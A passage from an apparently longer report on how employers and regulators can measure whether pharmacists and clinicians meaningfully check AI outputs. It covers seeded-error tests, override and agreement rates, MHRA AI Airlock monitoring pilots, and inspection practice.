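The formula assumes that the second pharmacist never misses an error. If they catch only 80 per cent of errors, the same assurance requires about 3,750 checks that find no errors. If both pharmacists make the same mistake, such as using the wrong kidney estimate for gabapentin, no number of checks will reveal it. An employer with little time for checking could sample more heavily from dangerous medicines such as methotrexate. It should report those results separately, because they don't apply to other prescriptions.

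Seeded errors are known mistakes that an employer places among real cases. They measure reviewers' performance more directly because the employer already knows the right answers. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 78 to 97 per cent. At those rates, they would miss between six and 44 of the 200 errors that the tool makes in 10,000 reviews. If they caught 450 of 500, the interval would narrow to about 87 to 92 per cent. A pharmacist who received two seeded errors a month would take just over two years to see 50, so in practice the results describe a team rather than an individual pharmacist.

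Seeding prescriptions with deliberate errors tests only whether pharmacists catch the kinds of errors that were seeded. A pharmacist who spots a tenfold overdose might still accept a dose from the wrong row of a dosing table. Seeding also makes errors more common, which improves detection, so an employer that adds one error to every 20 prescriptions will probably overestimate how many errors its pharmacists catch in routine work.

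Comparing the catch rate for seeded errors with the override rate is a useful check on both. If a tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of its errors would override at least 1.8 per cent of its outputs. If they override 0.3 per cent and still catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, the seeded errors are probably easier to catch than the real ones, or staff have learned to recognise them. The tool may also make fewer errors than the employer thinks.

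Manufacturers of injectable medicines already test people in a similar way. Annex 1 to the EU's GMP guide requires staff who inspect containers by eye to requalify at least once a year, using samples from a library of known defects. The test must take account of difficult conditions such as fatigue and limited inspection time. Seeding test cases is harder in a pharmacy, because a false prescription must never reach a patient and a careful pharmacist may ring the surgery about it. The software would have to withdraw each seeded case as soon as the pharmacist decided on it, and a named person would have to confirm the withdrawal.

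### Whether fewer patients come to harm

Catching most errors does little for patient safety if reviewers miss the dangerous ones. Incident reports are the usual evidence on harm, but a low number is ambiguous. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which covers a March 2025 meeting, says the agency was receiving few incident reports about AI medical devices. Participants suggested that the devices might be meeting the required standards, that users might not know what to report or how, or that effective monitoring was difficult. Some thought manufacturers avoided reporting because it could look like an admission of wrongdoing. Participants also saw anecdotal evidence of AI errors in the NHS.

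The number of near-miss reports is just as hard to interpret. If a pharmacy records twice as many AI errors this month, the tool may have got worse, the pharmacists may have become more careful, or they may have had more time to fill in the form. The descriptions are more useful than the total. If five reports described doses based on the wrong kidney estimate, the employer would know what to fix and which kind of error to seed next.

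To show that review reduces harm, researchers have to compare similar groups of patients. Serious harm is rare, so the groups must be large, which makes the comparison expensive. If one item in 10,000 causes harm under the existing procedure and a better form of review would halve this, a trial would need about 470,000 items in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A pharmacy that dispenses 10,000 items a month would take almost four years to supply one group, but a chain could supply both in a month with about 50 pharmacies in each group. The chain would also have to find the patients who were harmed, for instance through hospital records, because many would never tell the pharmacy.

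Local evaluations seldom come close to this. In a post on its inspectorate's blog, *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead* (2026), the MHRA calls many NHS evaluations of new technology weak and warns of strong incentives to overclaim the results. A hospital that justified its software by promising to save pharmacists' time has a reason to conclude that the review they still do is good enough.

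### Monitoring tools in the MHRA's AI Airlock

In the AI Airlock programme, the MHRA and developers of AI medical devices test how existing rules work in practice. The test most relevant to human oversight involved chest X-rays, not medicines. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes FAMOS, a dashboard made by the company Newton's Tree. FAMOS tracks the quality of the data going into an AI system, changes in the system's output, and how often staff agree with that output. A very high or rising rate of agreement may mean that staff have stopped checking.

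Newton's Tree tried FAMOS with four readers in Leeds and four in Glasgow, giving both groups a similar mix of normal and abnormal X-rays. In interim results, agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The report's summary calls this "a pattern of over-reliance", but the case study says only that the results may suggest susceptibility to automation bias.

The case study's wording is the better guide. Three of the Leeds readers were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and all worked between nine and five. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. The trial can't separate the effects of experience and fatigue, and the case study notes that one unusual reader could have driven the trend. Glasgow's X-rays also had twice as many image artefacts, such as jewellery.

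The MHRA workshop report points out that agreement also doesn't show who was right. The Glasgow trainees might have agreed more because they were learning from a good system. An agreement rate is more informative when the employer knows how accurate the AI is. If the AI reads 95 per cent of X-rays correctly and readers agree with it on 99 per cent, they must have accepted at least four wrong results in every 100.

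FAMOS showed that a hospital can collect such data with little delay. Workshop participants suggested that a change of, say, 5 per cent from a benchmark could prompt an investigation, or that a low threshold could trigger closer monitoring and a higher one an intervention. The pilot did not settle how to choose these thresholds. Participants also noted that the dashboard did not include demographic data, so it could miss a decline that affected only one group of patients.

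The same concern arose about tools that write text in the programme's second phase, which ended in March 2026. One was TORTUS, which drafts clinical notes from spoken consultations. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the developer acknowledges that detecting invented content and similar faults relies largely on compulsory review by the user. In real use, a filter for invented content cut the share of text that went beyond the product's intended purpose from 2.9 to 1.3 per cent. With the filter on, the notes scored 98.9 per cent for precision, roughly the share of their content that the consultation supported. If each note contained 30 statements, there would be about one unsupported statement in every three notes.

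Such a low error rate makes careful reading tedious, and experts at the programme's workshops expected users to check the notes less closely as they came to trust them. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) therefore concludes that oversight may not be a fixed safeguard. This is plausible and fits the research on automation bias, but it rests on the experts' expectations, since nobody in the programme measured a decline in scrutiny.

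The workshops also discussed how to detect inattention among clinicians using NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which condenses patients' notes into summaries that clinicians can edit and rate for quality. Participants suggested watching for shorter review times, fewer edits and less feedback. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which reports these suggestions, urges care because many other things influence how clinicians behave. For example, clinicians should have less to edit if the tool improves. An employer could distinguish improvement from inattention by rechecking a sample of the unedited summaries. Automated scoring can help with the volume, but the programme found that using one LLM to judge another was not enough by itself.

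Another developer, DeepX Health, asked whether it could plan in advance to withdraw clinicians' confirmation in stages. Its tool helps assess suspicious skin lesions in a pharmacy-based service, so the idea resembles Utah's plan for prescription renewals. Workshop participants thought reducing oversight would probably count as a significant change to a device, even if the model stayed the same. That seems right, because the clinician helps make the device safe.

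The MHRA programme report recommends that the agency issue guidance on how to demonstrate meaningful human oversight and how to tell when it weakens, and that manufacturers monitor whether oversight remains meaningful in use. A third phase is now taking applications and will focus on surveillance after a device goes on sale and on oversight throughout the device's life, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. These plans cover only medical devices, so they may not apply to software such as the repeat-prescription feature in the metformin case.

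### What inspectors of factories and safety departments examine

FDA inspectors visiting a drug factory read procedures, batch records and training files, and ask staff how they work. They can compare what the quality unit signed with what it could have known at the time. The clearest published finding about AI comes from the Purolea case, where inspectors learned of the AI agents because the company told them. If a company did not disclose its use of AI, inspectors could read an AI-written procedure without realising it, unless they asked who or what had drafted it.

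ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* explains that the EU's draft Annex 22 would require manufacturers to monitor operators who make decisions with help from a model. This would give inspectors more specific evidence to request, such as how many of the model's errors an operator catches. The draft sets no pass mark, so a manufacturer could meet the requirement with a weak test.

Inspectors are already preparing for the draft annex. PIC/S's *PIA calendar* lists a seminar for GMP inspectors that covers it. In November 2026, the PIC/S committee supported setting up a group of AI experts, according to Pütz's *AI in the GMP environment*. Such a group could help inspectors in different countries ask for the same evidence.

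Pharmacovigilance inspectors typically take a sample of cases, compare the original reports with the company's database, and check whether the company met its deadlines. If the Lisbon patient's case were in the sample, they would find that software had left out the antibiotics. They would miss reports that software had wrongly discarded, because those never became cases, so they should also sample discarded reports and merged duplicates.

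EU inspectors will have no dedicated guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance until the planned questions and answers appear. Until then, a company can't be sure an inspector will accept a sample of reviewed cases.

### What pharmacy inspectors examine

The GPhC inspects all pharmacies in Great Britain for evidence that they meet each of its standards, and publishes the results (see GPhC's *Pharmacy inspection reports*). Reports that discuss AI are hard to find, so pharmacies have little to show them what an inspector would accept. But inspectors already judge human checking in ways that would work for AI:

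- In GPhC's *Aspire Pharmacy (1032948)*, an improvement plan, the pharmacy had no clear process for accuracy checkers who were not pharmacists. This made it harder to ensure that the right professional did the clinical checks.
- Another pharmacy did not regularly monitor repeat orders or the orders it rejected, and had no formal audit of its prescribing service. The GPhC's *Registered pharmacy inspection report* concludes that it could not provide assurance that its safeguards worked.
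- An inspector found that a third pharmacy was not managing a private prescribing service safely, citing minimal clinical checks and "limited interventions" over medicines liable to misuse.
- Staff elsewhere told an inspector that they followed the usual written procedures, but their actual process was distinctly different. The policies that the superintendent sent afterwards did not mention the pharmacy and had no named author.

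The finding about limited interventions rests on the same reasoning as the override calculation. If a pharmacy supplies large quantities of risky medicines and its pharmacists hardly ever object, that is evidence of weak review. An inspector could ask a pharmacy with an AI dose checker how often pharmacists overrule it, and whether anyone has checked the prescriptions it passed.

It is unclear how strictly inspectors would treat a poor answer. Under their decision framework, they are more likely to judge a standard unmet the greater the impact on patient safety, according to Pharmacy Business' *GPhC inspector framework update*. However, PDA's *How bad must pharmacy premises be before regulatory action is taken* criticises a report that passed a pharmacy on every standard, although the inspector had found ten out-of-date medicines and staff who did not always have time for training. If inspectors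 don't count lack of time against a pharmacy, they are overlooking one of the main conditions for real oversight.

The GPhC also checks its own inspectors' work, with a senior inspector reviewing each report, according to Pharmacy Magazine. The magazine also reported an older analysis in which 40.1 per cent of pharmacies in Scotland were rated "good", against 16.0 per cent in England. Scottish pharmacies may have been better, or inspectors there more generous. The GPhC had not investigated the difference further. It could test this by having inspectors from both countries judge the same pharmacies independently.

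In the US, each state's board of pharmacy decides how to inspect. Inspectors commonly look at licences, controlled-drug records and whether the pharmacy can identify the pharmacist who verified a prescription. Knowing who verified it establishes who is accountable, but not how well they checked. The boards have no binding national guide for examining AI, so inspectors could question a pharmacy chain about it in detail in one state and not at all in another.

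### Published results and objections to measuring staff

Utah's prescribing pilot came close to publishing a check of its human reviewers, but the second physician apparently did not recheck the renewals that the first had approved. The FDA could insert errors into Elsa's summaries of old applications and publish the share its reviewers catch, which would measure how well they check Elsa's output without revealing any company's data.

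One objection to measuring reviewers is that managers will judge individuals on small samples. Suppose 100 pharmacists each catch 90 per cent of errors on average, and each receives ten seeded errors. About seven will miss three or more by chance. A manager might send those seven for retraining even though they are as accurate as the other 93.

Participants in the MHRA workshop of February 2026 attributed over-reliance to the system, the clinical environment and the pressure of work rather than to failings of individual users. On this view, a low score may be due more to a pharmacy's staffing than to the pharmacist. But the FAMOS case study recommends examining individual results, because an average can hide one person who accepts everything. Employers need both kinds of analysis. If everyone's catch rate falls after six in the evening, the employer should change the rota, but someone whose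 rate is low on every shift may need help.

Staff can also learn to meet a target without reviewing outputs properly. A target for review time encourages people to leave the screen open, and a target for overrides encourages needless ones, which delay patients' medicines. Employers can reduce this by not setting targets for either and relying more on random rechecks, which are harder to manipulate. They should count wrongly rejected outputs as well as missed errors, so that a pharmacist can't get a good score by rejecting everything.

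Secret tests may also damage trust, especially if staff already feel watched. Telling staff that seeded errors exist, but not when to expect one, keeps most of the test's value. Some pharmacists would accept this, since those in the Michigan focus groups proposed intentional errors themselves. In the EU, counting the results without AI scoring would also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Punishment is the hardest issue because staff who fear it will stop reporting near misses, and the employer will lose some of its best information about how the tool fails. Employers should use individual results mainly for feedback and training. Discipline is justified when someone repeatedly approves outputs without opening the evidence, despite having the time and access to do so.
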